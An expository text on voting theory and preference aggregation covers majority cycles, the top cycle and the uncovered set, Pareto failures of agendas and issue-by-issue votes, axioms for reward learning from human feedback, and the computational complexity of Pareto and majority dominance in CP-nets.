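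These results assume rankings without ties. Agents' rankings of matchings do have ties, because an agent who gets the same object in two matchings is indifferent between them. The test for matchings therefore compares supporters with opponents and ignores indifferent agents. Kavitha and colleagues derived their result that two matchings are enough from the fact that every Pareto optimal pair of matchings has at least as many supporters as opponents against any rival matching. A pair is Pareto optimal if no other pair gives some agent a better best object without giving another agent a worse one.

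Suppose agents rank the rooms in a large house. A pair of matchings can be treated as two copies of each room, with each agent holding at most one copy. If a rival matching gives Ann a room she prefers to her own, two other agents must hold the copies of that room, or she could have had one. The rival matching gives those two agents something else. Each of them either prefers the pair or also gains from the rival, in which case two more agents hold copies of the room that agent would move to.

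Following these links gives a tree that splits in two at every agent who prefers the rival. The links can't form a loop, because then every agent on it could move to a room they prefer, and the pair wouldn't be Pareto optimal. Every branch therefore ends at an agent who prefers the pair. A tree that splits in two at each step has more ends than splits, so these agents outnumber those who prefer the rival.

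Such a pair is easy to find when nobody is indifferent between two rooms. The agents take turns picking their favourite from the remaining copies of the rooms. If a university doubles the places on every course, it can therefore find an allocation that no allocation of the original places would beat in a majority vote.

Two matchings may not be enough when agents can't compare some objects, as in the house with the balcony room, because a Pareto optimal pair may not exist. If there are also limits on which objects the organiser can hand out together, such as courses that need the same lecture hall, the number of matchings needed can equal the number of agents. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* (2025) proves that two are enough in the roommates problem, where people pair up with one another, if nobody is indifferent between two possible partners.

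## Whether voting procedures respect unanimity and majority

A chain of majority comparisons can end at an outcome that every agent likes less than another on the list. This can happen even though each single comparison respects unanimous preferences, since c majority dominates d whenever every agent prefers c to d.

Suppose the owner of home c also offers d, an identical home next door at a higher rent. The three friends have these rankings:

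- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.
- Agent 2: b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a.
- Agent 3: c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b.

This is Condorcet's profile with d placed directly below c in every ranking. All three agents prefer c to d, the more expensive of the two homes. But agents 2 and 3 prefer even d to a, so d beats a, a beats b, and b beats c, each by two votes to one. Since c beats d, the four homes form a cycle, and all of them are in the top cycle, the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it.

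### Voting in a fixed order

The friends can end up with d if they vote on two homes at a time and keep the winner. They start with c against b, and b wins. Then a beats b, and d beats a. They sign the lease on d although they could have had the same home for less.

A different majority decides each of these votes. Agents 1 and 2 remove c, agents 1 and 3 remove b, and agents 2 and 3 remove a, so no agent wins every vote. The agents never compare d with c, because c has already been removed when d comes up.

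With four outcomes there are twelve such agendas, because the order of the first two does not matter. In this profile, five of them select b, three select a, three select c and one selects d.

Friends who know one another's rankings could avoid the mistake. In the second vote, agent 1 prefers a to b, but she can foresee that a would then lose to d, her last choice, while b would beat d. If she votes for b, b wins both that vote and the next. The bad result therefore depends on people voting at each step for the home they like better, without looking ahead.

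If three agents rank four outcomes at random, this situation arises with probability 1 in 96. Everyone must rank c above d. The chain from d to a to b to c then requires each of the three rankings above to occur exactly once, by the same count of votes as for a cycle of three. There are 6 ways to assign these rankings to the agents and 24 ways to name the outcomes, which gives 144 of the 13,824 possible profiles. A given agenda selects the dominated outcome in only 1 profile out of 1,152.

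Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, consider this drawback of the top cycle tolerable because large electorates are rarely unanimous about anything and most real elections have a Condorcet winner, which is then the only member of the top cycle. This is a good defence for elections but a weaker one for a small committee comparing many variants of the same few proposals, since its members may well agree that one variant is worse than another.

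### Covering and the uncovered set

A chain of majorities from a Pareto dominated outcome back to the outcome that dominates it has at least three steps. Suppose everyone prefers c to d, and a majority prefers d to a. That majority also prefers c to a, so a can't beat c, and no two-step chain leads from d to c. The failure therefore needs at least four outcomes, and a procedure can avoid it by ignoring chains of three or more steps.

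When there are no ties, x **covers** y if x beats y and also beats every outcome that y beats. The **uncovered set** consists of the outcomes that no other outcome covers. Equivalently, an uncovered outcome beats every other outcome either directly or through a third outcome, which it beats and which beats the other. This is because if x beats y but doesn't cover it, then y beats some z that x doesn't beat, and since there are no ties, z beats x.

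Among the four homes, d beats only a, while c beats both a and d, so c covers d. Nothing covers the other three. For example, only a beats b, but a doesn't cover b because b beats c and a doesn't. The uncovered set is therefore a, b and c.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) describes the top cycle and the uncovered set as ways of breaking majority cycles. Both delete some of the majority results and select the outcomes that are not beaten in any remaining result. The top cycle comes from deleting every result that lies on a cycle, including the unanimous preference for c over d. The uncovered set comes from deleting only the results that lie on cycles of three outcomes. A unanimous preference never lies on a cycle of three, so it is never deleted.

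Pareto dominance thus implies covering, and every uncovered outcome is Pareto optimal. The argument also works for agents who leave some pairs unordered, provided a majority means more than half of the whole group. The converse is false. If agent 1 instead prefers d to c, then c still beats d by two votes to one and no other result changes, so c still covers d, but no outcome Pareto dominates d any more.

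These two profiles have the same majority relation. That relation is enough to show that a, b and c are Pareto optimal, but not that d is. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein proved in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) that, in general, the uncovered set contains exactly the outcomes that can be shown to be Pareto optimal from the majority relation alone.

As shown above, every uncovered outcome qualifies. To show that no covered outcome does, the proof constructs a profile that has the same majority results and in which every covered outcome is Pareto dominated. The construction resembles McGarvey's. Two agents agree only that each covered outcome is worse than a chosen outcome that covers it. Further pairs of agents then supply the remaining majority results. If such a pair ranks v above w, it must also rank above w any outcome that dominates v. That ranking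 matches an original majority result, because any outcome that covers v also beats w.

A procedure that uses only the majority relation therefore always selects Pareto optimal outcomes if and only if it always selects from the uncovered set. This theorem allows the number of agents to vary. In one example, three agents can produce the majority results, but five are needed for the covered outcome to also be Pareto dominated. If we know that there are only three agents, it may therefore be possible to select a covered outcome without risking Pareto dominance.

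Ties complicate the definition of covering. Miller first studied the relation in 1980 for an odd number of voters with strict preferences, and his *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) lists many variants. The theorem uses Richard McKelvey's version, in which x covers y if x beats y, every outcome that beats x also beats y, and every outcome that at least ties with x at least ties with y.

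The uncovered set respects unanimity, but voters can manipulate it more easily than the top cycle. Brandt and Lederer count a false ballot as successful if the voter prefers every outcome it adds to the selection to every outcome selected before, and every outcome selected afterwards to every outcome it removes. They proved that the top cycle is the only margin-based rule that prevents such ballots from succeeding and meets two mild conditions: every set of outcomes wins under some profile, and copying the whole electorate does not change the result. They also cite a 2016 theorem by Brandt and Geist that no rule based only on the majority relation can both prevent this kind of manipulation and always select Pareto optimal outcomes.

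A group can have both advantages if it first strikes out the Pareto dominated outcomes and then takes the top cycle of the rest. To do this, it must know which preferences are unanimous, and it can't learn that from the margins alone. The friends would strike out d and be left with Condorcet's profile, in which the three remaining homes are tied.

### Majority comparison of assignments

Pareto dominated outcomes in the top cycle are probably rare in elections, but they are normal when a group uses majorities to decide who gets what. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied n agents who each rank n houses and receive one of them. As with the matchings in the previous section, one assignment beats another if more agents prefer it than prefer the other, and Pareto dominance is meant in the strong sense.

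Majority cycles are common here. If three agents rank three houses the same way, every assignment loses a majority vote to the one in which the agent with the best house takes the worst and the other two each move up a place.

With five or more agents, the top cycle can have only five sizes: one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all. It has one member when all agents have different favourites, since each can then get her favourite. It has two when just two agents compete for the same favourite and have the same second choice, which is nobody else's favourite. In every other case, it leaves out at most two assignments.

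The top cycle therefore hardly narrows the choice. Five agents can be assigned five houses in 120 ways. Suppose two of the agents disagree about which of two houses is better. In six of the assignments, each of them has the house the other prefers, so both would gain by swapping. If the top cycle is one of the large ones, it leaves out at most two assignments, so it contains at least four of these six. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven agents in which an assignment gives many of them their last choice, yet the group could reach it from any other assignment through a series of votes without a majority ever opposing a step.

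Majority results are also more informative about assignments than about candidates. When two assignments differ only in that Ann and Bob have exchanged houses, a win for one means that both prefer the house they have in it, and a tie means that they rank the two houses in the same order. We can reconstruct almost the whole preference profile from many such comparisons, and with four or more agents, over 99% of the possible majority relations come from a single profile. The majority relation therefore determines exactly which assignments are Pareto optimal, whereas in an election it may not determine whether a covered outcome is Pareto optimal.

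Every Pareto optimal assignment is in the top cycle and beats or ties with at least half of all assignments. The agents can find a Pareto optimal assignment by picking houses in turn, but for some picking orders, another assignment covers the result. Suppose Ann ranks the houses a ≻ c ≻ b, Bob ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c and Carol ranks them b ≻ a ≻ c. If Ann picks first, then Bob, then Carol, Ann gets a, Bob gets b and Carol gets c, her last choice. Assigning c to Ann, a to Bob and b to Carol would give Ann her second choice and the other two their first. This second assignment covers the first, although both are Pareto optimal.

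Brandt and colleagues tested how much the uncovered set narrows the choice by checking all 9,078,630 profiles of five agents that differ by more than a relabelling, and 1,000 random profiles of seven agents. In both cases, McKelvey's version of the uncovered set most often had two members, out of 120 possible assignments for five agents and 5,040 for seven. Whether there is a fast method for finding an uncovered assignment remains open. One candidate is to give as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. An exhaustive search confirmed that such assignments are always uncovered with up to five agents.

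### Voting issue by issue

A group can violate unanimity even without a chain of votes between whole outcomes. Suppose the friends have moved in and vote separately on buying a sofa, a television and a piano. They can afford two, but if they bought all three they couldn't pay the rent. We can write each outcome as three digits, 1 for an item they buy and 0 for one they don't. Agent 1's favourite is 110, agent 2's is 101 and agent 3's is 011. All three rank 111 last.

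If each friend votes for the items in their favourite outcome, each item gets two votes out of three, so they buy all three. Every friend prefers any other outcome, including 000, in which they buy nothing. If 000 is everyone's second choice, it is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats each friend's favourite by two votes to one and all other outcomes unanimously.

As with the agenda, this happens because each of the three majorities is a different pair of agents, so no agent belongs to all three. It could not happen with two issues, because any two majorities share a member. The winning combination is then that member's favourite, and nothing can Pareto dominate an agent's favourite.

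The failure can occur even if every agent judges each item separately, unlike in the budget example, where whether agent 1 wants a piano depends on what else the group buys. Suppose an agent loses 3 points if the group buys the item she opposes, and 1 point for each item she wants that the group doesn't buy. Then each agent loses 3 points under 111 and only 2 under 000, so all three prefer to buy nothing. Each agent wins the votes on the two items she wants but loses the vote that matters most to her. We can call this a bad result without comparing different people's stakes, as we had to in the vote on the night bus, because every agent prefers 000 to 111.

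When agents judge the issues separately, voting issue by issue at least selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose the Condorcet winner differed from the selected outcome on some issue. Changing the Condorcet winner to match the selected outcome on that issue alone would give an outcome that a majority prefers, which is a contradiction. When there is no Condorcet winner, as in the example with points, the method can select a result that nobody wants. Voting on whole outcomes would avoid this, but with only ten yes-or-no issues, agents would have to consider 1,024 outcomes.

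### Which procedures pass both tests

The table below compares common procedures for agents with complete rankings. Among these, Copeland's rule selects the outcome that beats the most others, counting a tie as half a win. Kemeny's rule scores each possible ranking by the number of pairwise preferences, across all agents, that it agrees with, and selects the outcome at the top of the highest-scoring ranking.

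| Procedure | Selects only Pareto optimal outcomes | Selects the Condorcet winner if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes: the winner is somebody's favourite | No: it ignores everything below first place |
| Borda | Yes: the better outcome scores more on every ballot | No: other outcomes affect the scores |
| Instant runoff | Yes: a dominated outcome has no first places while the better one remains | No: the Condorcet winner may drop out early for lack of first places |
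| Copeland | Yes: the better outcome has more wins | Yes: no other outcome wins every comparison |
| Kemeny | Yes: exchanging the two outcomes gives a better ranking | Yes: moving it to the top gives a better ranking |
| Uncovered set | Yes: Pareto dominance implies covering | Yes: it covers everything else |
| Top cycle | No: it contains d in the example of the four homes | Yes: it is the only member |
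| Fixed agenda | No: one agenda selects d in the same example | Yes: it wins every vote once it enters |

A dominated outcome also can't win under instant runoff when neither it nor the outcome that dominates it has any first places. The better outcome may be eliminated first, but it has no votes to pass on, so the dominated outcome still has none.

Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking that puts y above x when everyone prefers x to y can't have the most points. Swapping x and y makes the ranking agree with everyone about that pair. For any z between them, everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, and everyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y, so the swap can't reduce agreement about z. The new ranking therefore has more points than the old one.

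*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) states that every standard voting method satisfies the Pareto condition. This claim is too strong if the top cycle and fixed agendas count as standard. In the example of the four homes, the other procedures avoid d. Borda selects c, Kemeny selects b, Copeland ties b and c, and plurality and the uncovered set leave a, b and c.

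Borda can fail the majority test with only five voters. If three voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a, then a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so a is the Condorcet winner and also the first choice of a majority. But with two points for first place and one for second, a scores 3 × 2 = 6, while b scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and wins.

As in Dasgupta and Maskin's election, the result depends on a Pareto dominated outcome, c. If c were removed, a would win by three points to two. But a Condorcet winner can't come last under the Borda count, because its margins are all positive and so its score is always above average.

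The table doesn't show how often a procedure marked "no" fails. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, measured this by simulating elections in which 50 voters chose committees of one to six members from seven candidates, under many assumptions about how voters' rankings arise. One test was whether a rule selects a committee whose members all beat every outsider, when such a committee exists. On average, a version of Borda failed this test in 12.5% of elections, single transferable vote in 44.2% and a version of plurality in 61.9%. A neural network they trained to break as few conditions as possible failed it in 1.5%.

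In the Pareto test, each voter approves her top k candidates, where k is the number of seats. A committee fails if another committee contains at least as many of every voter's approved candidates and more of at least one voter's. The failure rates were 0.4% for Borda, 11.8% for single transferable vote and 22.7% for plurality. So rules that never select a Pareto-dominated winner for one seat can still select a dominated committee, much as the friends' sensible votes on single items produced a set of purchases that nobody wanted.

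Researchers have applied the same two conditions to a statistical method that developers use to train language models from human feedback, which fits one utility function to everyone's pooled comparisons. The utility is typically a weighted sum of an outcome's numerical features, with weights that minimise a penalty for comparisons the function gets wrong. Ge and colleagues proved that such a fit can reverse a unanimous preference, and can depart from the majority ranking even when some choice of weights would reproduce it. One reason is that misranking two outcomes with similar features adds little to the penalty, so the fit may reverse a unanimous preference between them to better match disputed comparisons between outcomes that differ more. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard fit ranks outcomes as Borda does if the utility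 function can take any form, and it respects majorities if a single person judges each pair. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that polynomials of any fixed degree can still fail both conditions. For weighted sums, they could guarantee the Pareto condition in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, but majority consistency could still fail. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both conditions if a weighted sum can represent each voter's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped that assumption and let each outcome's utility deviate from the weighted sum by as little as the two conditions require. These corrections aren't available for new outcomes, so they also developed a method that penalises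 violations by the weighted sum itself. On one real dataset, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard fit.

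## Computing dominance when outcomes are combinations of features

The friends who voted on a sofa, a television and a piano had eight outcomes to compare. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so n features give 2^n outcomes. On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Californians also voted on eleven referenda, which had 2,048 possible combined outcomes. Thirty features give more than a billion outcomes, too many for anyone to rank one by one.

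Storing rankings is also a problem. There are (2^n)! possible rankings of 2^n outcomes, so with thirty features, a file format that can record any ranking needs almost 4 gigabytes per agent. There are fewer short descriptions than rankings, so a notation can be compact only if it limits agents to preferences with some regular structure.

### Conditional tables and improving flips

CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 1999, make use of the way a preference about one feature often depends on only a few others. Those others are called the feature's parents. Each feature has a table with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row gives the value the agent prefers for that feature, other things being equal. If thirty yes-or-no features have at most three parents each, the net has at most 240 rows.

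Suppose Alice is planning a dinner with meat or fish and with red or white wine. Her net has three rows:

- Main course: meat ≻ fish.
- Wine, if the main course is meat: red ≻ white.
- Wine, if the main course is fish: white ≻ red.

An improving flip changes one feature to the value that the agent prefers in the relevant row. Starting from fish with red wine, Alice can improve the menu by changing the wine to white, then the fish to meat, and then the wine back to red. An agent prefers β to α when a chain of improving flips leads from α to β. Alice's three rows therefore give a complete ranking:

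meat with red ≻ meat with white ≻ fish with white ≻ fish with red.

Chuck prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, whatever the other feature is. He likes meat with red best and fish with white least. No chain of improving flips leads from meat with white to fish with red, or the reverse, because the only improving flip from either menu leads to meat with red. The two menus are therefore incomparable for him, like the two apartments for the buyer who wanted a home both large and cheap.

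Chuck may be able to compare meat and white wine with fish and red wine even though his CP-net leaves them unordered. He may know that he cares more about the main course than about the wine, but his tables can't express that. Under an equivalent definition that Lukasiewicz and Malizia mention, a net implies a preference only if every ranking that fits all its tables agrees. Chuck's tables fit one ranking that puts meat and white above fish and red, and another that does the reverse. An unordered pair in a CP-net may thus be one that the agent can't compare or one that nobody asked about, and in both cases majority dominance counts the agent against the outcome with more support.

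### Three guests and four menus

Bob thinks about the wine first, and he prefers white to red. With white wine he prefers fish to meat, and with red wine he prefers meat to fish. His ranking is fish with white ≻ meat with white ≻ meat with red ≻ fish with red.

Rossi and colleagues' name for a collection of m such nets, one for each agent, is an mCP-net. The nets of Alice, Bob and Chuck reproduce the results that Lukasiewicz and Malizia report for their own dinner with three guests:

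| Pair of menus | Alice | Bob | Chuck | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meat/red and meat/white | first | second | first | majority, for the first |
| meat/red and fish/white | first | second | first | majority, for the first |
| meat/red and fish/red | first | first | first | Pareto, for the first |
| meat/white and fish/white | first | second | first | majority, for the first |
| meat/white and fish/red | first | first | incomparable | majority, for the first |
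| fish/white and fish/red | first | first | second | majority, for the first |

Fish with red is the only Pareto-dominated menu, so the other three are Pareto optimal. Meat with red is the majority optimum because it beats every other menu by a majority. There is no Pareto optimum, since no menu Pareto dominates all the others.

We can check every pair of four menus by hand. But with thirty features, each outcome has more than a billion alternatives, so we need a shortcut that works directly on the tables.

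We can find an agent's favourite outcome in a single sweep through the features if the net is acyclic, which means that no feature influences itself through a chain of parents. We first give each feature without parents its preferred value. We then give each remaining feature its preferred value given its parents' values, always settling the parents first. For Bob, this gives white wine and then fish. The result is the agent's only optimal outcome. With thirty features, the sweep takes thirty steps. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes requires a different method.

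### What makes a question hard

Computer scientists group yes-or-no questions into classes according to the resources needed to answer them. Five classes matter here:

- **P:** a known kind of method answers the question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP:** every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, although finding the proof may take very long.
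- **co-NP:** every "no" has such a proof.
- **Σ₂P:** the question has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a certain condition holds?", where the condition is quick to check.
- **Π₂P:** the question has the form "is there, for every x, a y such that a certain condition holds?"

Σ₂P and Π₂P make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A chess player faces a question of the Σ₂P form when looking for a move that works against every reply. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and we can quickly translate every other question in the class into it. Researchers believe all five classes are different. If so, no method answers an NP-complete question quickly in every case, and questions complete for the second level are harder still.

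Lukasiewicz and Malizia studied acyclic nets with yes-or-no features and a limited number of paths from one feature to another. Some acyclic nets have chains of flips whose length grows exponentially with the number of features. The limit on paths keeps the chains short enough to serve as proofs. For these nets, the results are as follows:

| Question | Pareto dominance | Majority dominance |
|---|---|---|
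| Does β dominate α? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is α optimal? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an optimal outcome? | always yes | Σ₂P-complete |
| Is α the optimum? | in P | Π₂P-complete |
| Is there an optimum? | in P | at least as hard as Π₂P |

To prove that β Pareto dominates α, we can give a chain of improving flips from α to β for each agent. For majority dominance, chains for more than half of the agents are enough. To prove that α is not optimal, we give an outcome that dominates it and the chains from α to that outcome. Each of these two problems is as hard under Pareto dominance as under majority dominance, because most of the work is finding chains for single agents.

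These results replaced much looser bounds from 2004, when Rossi and colleagues gave procedures that mostly compare outcomes exhaustively. Their procedure for finding a majority optimal outcome compares every outcome with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for ten features and a billion billion for thirty. An exponential procedure sets only an upper limit on how hard a question is, so a fast method may still exist, and one does for some of the questions about Pareto optimum outcomes.

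### Why unanimity is cheaper to check

A Pareto optimal outcome always exists, since nothing can Pareto dominate an agent's favourite.

A Pareto optimum must be every agent's favourite outcome, ranked above all others. To test a candidate, we look up each feature in each agent's tables to check whether changing that feature alone would be an improvement. If an agent's net is acyclic and no single change improves the outcome, that outcome is the agent's favourite. With thirty features, this takes thirty lookups per agent, with no need to compare the candidate with each of the billion other outcomes.

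The shortcut works because we can check unanimity one agent at a time, and the candidate fails if any agent has a different favourite. With majorities, different agents may support the candidate against different rivals. When the three friends all had "buy nothing" as their second choice, it was the Condorcet winner although it was nobody's favourite, so we would not have found it by checking favourites. Confirming a majority optimum is a question of the Π₂P form, because we have to show that for every rival there are enough agents with a chain of flips from the rival to the candidate.

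An outcome is majority optimal if, for every rival, no majority of agents prefers the rival. Such an outcome may not exist even for very small nets, because the majority preferences of four agents over two yes-or-no features can form a cycle through all four outcomes.

These questions can be hard even with few agents. Testing dominance is NP-complete for a single agent. Checking optimality is easy for one agent but co-NP-complete for two. Deciding whether a majority optimal outcome exists is already Σ₂P-complete with six agents. Checking whether an outcome is a majority optimum is easy for two agents, because a majority of two is both of them, but Π₂P-complete for three.

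The last entry in the table gives only a lower bound. In *Pareto and Majority Voting in mCP-nets*, Lukasiewicz and Malizia explain the upper bound by splitting the question in two. A majority optimum exists exactly when some outcome is majority optimal and every majority optimal outcome is an optimum, because when an optimum exists, no other outcome is optimal. One condition is a Σ₂P question and the other a Π₂P question, so the full question is no harder than answering one of each. In 2022 they still listed its exact complexity as unknown.

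### A logic problem written as preferences

The proof that dominance is hard starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether we can make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. Lukasiewicz and Malizia turn any such formula into a CP-net for one agent who prefers a certain outcome β to another outcome α exactly when the formula can be true. Their example has two clauses:

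(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₄).

The six terms inside the brackets are literals, and the formula is true when each clause has at least one true literal. The net has sixteen features, which can be off or on:

- **Variable features:** each variable xᵢ has a feature Tᵢ for "true" and a feature Fᵢ for "false". The agent always prefers these on.
- **Literal features:** each of the six literals has one. The agent prefers the feature for xᵢ on while Tᵢ is on and Fᵢ is off, and the feature for "not xᵢ" on while Fᵢ is on and Tᵢ is off. Otherwise she prefers it off.
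- **Clause features:** each of the two clauses has one. The agent prefers it on while at least one of the clause's literal features is on, and off otherwise.

In α, all sixteen features are off. In β, the variable and clause features are on and the literal features are off. The formula is true if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, and this gives a chain of improving flips from α to β:

1. Turn on T₁ and F₂.
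2. Turn on the literal feature for x₁ in the first clause and the one for "not x₂" in the second.
3. Turn on both clause features.
4. Turn on the six remaining variable features.
5. Turn off the two literal features, which the agent now prefers off because T and F are both on for every variable.

From β, the agent would also like to turn the clause features off again, but the chain can stop before that.

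Conversely, suppose some chain leads from α to β. Each clause feature must come on at some point in the chain, and a literal feature in that clause must come on before it. Once a variable feature is on, it stays on. For each variable, the chain therefore passes through a stage where only T is on or a stage where only F is on, but never both. The literals used in the chain therefore can't contradict one another, and making them all true satisfies the formula.

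For the contradictory formula "x and not x", one clause requires T to come on before F and the other requires F to come on before T, so no chain leads from α to β. No chain leads from β to α either, because the variable features stay on. The two outcomes are therefore incomparable.

The literal features are off in both α and β, but every chain turns some of them on and then off again. We therefore can't compare two outcomes by looking only at the features on which they differ.

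A similar construction shows that checking Pareto optimality is hard for two agents. Each agent has two copies of the net, and the two agents' copies are connected in opposite directions. Agent 1 can improve the second copy only after she has turned on all clause features in the first, and agent 2 can improve the first copy only after he has turned on all clause features in the second. If the formula is satisfiable, both agents can make improvements in both copies and reach an outcome they both prefer to having every feature off. If it isn't, agent 1 can improve only the first copy and agent 2 only the second. They have no improvement in common, so the outcome with every feature off is Pareto optimal.

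### The max and rank rules

Under max dominance, β's supporters must outnumber the opponents and, separately, the agents who can't compare β with α. This makes several questions harder than they are under majority dominance. Suppose there are four supporters, two opponents and three agents who can't compare the pair. A chain of flips can prove the preference of each of the first six. No such chain exists for the other three, and we have to rule out that they prefer α, because if all three did, there would be five opponents. Majority dominance doesn't require this step because it treats everyone who isn't a supporter alike.

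Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that testing max dominance is complete for the class Θ₂P, which allows a limited number of NP questions in succession. Checking whether an outcome is max optimal is Π₂P-complete. Malizia (2018), in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets*, placed deciding whether a max optimal outcome exists at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above the same question for majority dominance. Checking whether an outcome is a max optimum is no harder than checking whether it is a majority optimum, and max and majority dominance are identical for up to three agents.

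The rank rule takes far less computation. Rossi and colleagues define the rank of an outcome as the smallest number of flips between it and the agent's favourite, and the outcome with the lowest total rank over all agents wins. They computed ranks by exploring all outcomes. Lukasiewicz and Malizia noticed that in an acyclic net with yes-or-no features, the rank is the number of features on which an outcome differs from the favourite, because changing these features to the favourite's values one by one, parents first, improves the outcome at every step. To find a rank optimal outcome for the group, we give each feature the value that occurs most often among the agents' favourites.

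This is fast because it uses almost none of the information in the tables. Alice's favourite is meat with red wine. Fish with red differs from it in one feature and fish with white in two, so the rank rule puts fish with red ahead of fish with white, although she prefers white wine with fish. If every guest had Alice's net, the rule would reverse a unanimous preference.

The rank rule can even select the worst outcome for everyone. Suppose the first of the three friends prefers not to have a piano, the second a television, and the third a sofa. Without the item they dislike, each friend wants both of the others, and with it they want neither. Each friend's favourite outcome is then to buy the other two items, and their last choice is to buy all three. Each item appears in two of the three favourites, so the rank rule selects all three items. This example contradicts the statement by Rossi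 and colleagues that rank optimal outcomes are always Pareto optimal.

Even the fast methods may not gain much from additional processors on very large nets. Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that comparing ranks and deciding whether a Pareto optimum exists are P-complete. Researchers believe that such problems consist largely of steps that must be done in order. The proof builds a net that simulates an electronic circuit. Each gate has one feature, with a table that makes the agent prefer the value the gate would output, so finding the agent's favourite outcome amounts to running the circuit.

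### Searching in practice

These results describe the worst case, and a program may still run quickly on the nets that people submit. Several methods use SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true and are often much faster than their worst-case bounds.

One method starts by comparing neighbours, which are outcomes that differ in a single feature. Each agent's preference between two neighbours is given by one row of one table, and no agent finds them incomparable. An outcome can be majority optimal only if no majority prefers one of its neighbours to it. In the dinner example, only meat with red passes this test, because every other menu has a neighbour that a majority prefers. A solver can search for outcomes that pass the test, and the program then has to compare only these candidates with the more distant outcomes.

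According to Lukasiewicz and Malizia, researchers have used this approach to find majority optimal outcomes and the majority optimum, even when the nets are cyclic. Later work extended it to incomplete nets and to features with more than two values.

Deciding whether any outcome passes the local test, by beating all its neighbours, is still NP-complete, and an outcome that passes may lose to one that differs in several features. In the worst case, a program for majority optimal outcomes needs two nested searches, one for candidates and one for a rival to each, and a program for max optimal outcomes needs three. Lukasiewicz and Malizia point out that translating the max optimal problem into an ordinary formula for a SAT solver would make the formula extremely large. Programmers would instead need slower solvers that handle formulas containing "for every" and "there is".

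Other researchers have tried to make it faster to compare two outcomes for each agent. The comparison is fast when the net's connections form no loop, even if we ignore their direction. If all agents have such nets, testing Pareto or majority dominance is also fast, because we can test each agent and count how many prefer the outcome. For more complicated nets, Laing and colleagues score outcomes in a way that gives more weight to features that influence others. If an agent prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome always scores higher, which the rank rule does not guarantee. A program can therefore reject any claim that a lower-scoring outcome is better, and can skip many useless flips when it looks for a chain.

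### Voting on one feature at a time

All these methods are forms of global voting, in which agents submit their whole nets. In sequential voting, agents vote on one feature at a time and learn each result before the next vote. With thirty features, each agent answers thirty simple questions and the organiser only has to count the votes.

The agents can answer without guessing if some order of the features puts parents before children in every net. Sequential voting in that order also finds the majority optimum when there is one. The argument is the same as for issues that agents judge separately, except that we look at the first feature in the order on which the result and the optimum differ. We choose the first because no agent's preference on it depends on later features.

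Alice and Bob have no such order, because her choice of wine depends on the main course and his choice of main course depends on the wine. Suppose the guests vote on the wine first, and Alice votes for white because she expects fish. White wins with Bob's support, and Alice and Chuck then choose meat. The guests end up with meat and white wine, although two of the three prefer meat with red. If they voted on the main course first, Bob would have to guess the wine, but Alice and Chuck would get meat with red however he voted.

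Lukasiewicz and Malizia regard a shared order as quite a restrictive assumption, and two guests are enough to violate it. The guests could instead hold a single vote on features they can't separate. For this dinner, that means voting on whole menus, which is manageable because there are only four. If many features depend on one another in different ways for different agents, these joint votes cover so many combinations that sequential voting loses its advantage.

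### Tables with missing rows

A standard CP-net requires a complete preference table for each feature, so a feature with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets* (Haret, Novaro and Grandi, 2018) lets agents state preferences only for the cases they care about. Two outcomes that differ in only one feature may then be incomparable for an agent if none of the agent's statements covers that difference.

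This freedom makes it easy for an agent to contradict herself. In one example, a visitor to New York prefers staying in Queens to Brooklyn, and Brooklyn to Manhattan. She also says that among expensive places she prefers Manhattan to Queens, which makes her preferences for expensive places circular. A standard net can't contain such a contradiction if it is acyclic, meaning that no features influence each other in a circle. An acyclic net with incomplete tables can, and checking whether it does is co-NP-complete.

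Comparing two outcomes also becomes harder, and is PSPACE-complete even for a single agent whose statements are consistent. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. Lukasiewicz and Malizia note that almost all the corresponding questions for groups are also PSPACE-hard, whichever of the rules the group uses. Unanimity loses most of its computational advantage in such nets, because working out what one agent prefers can be as hard as working out the result of the vote.
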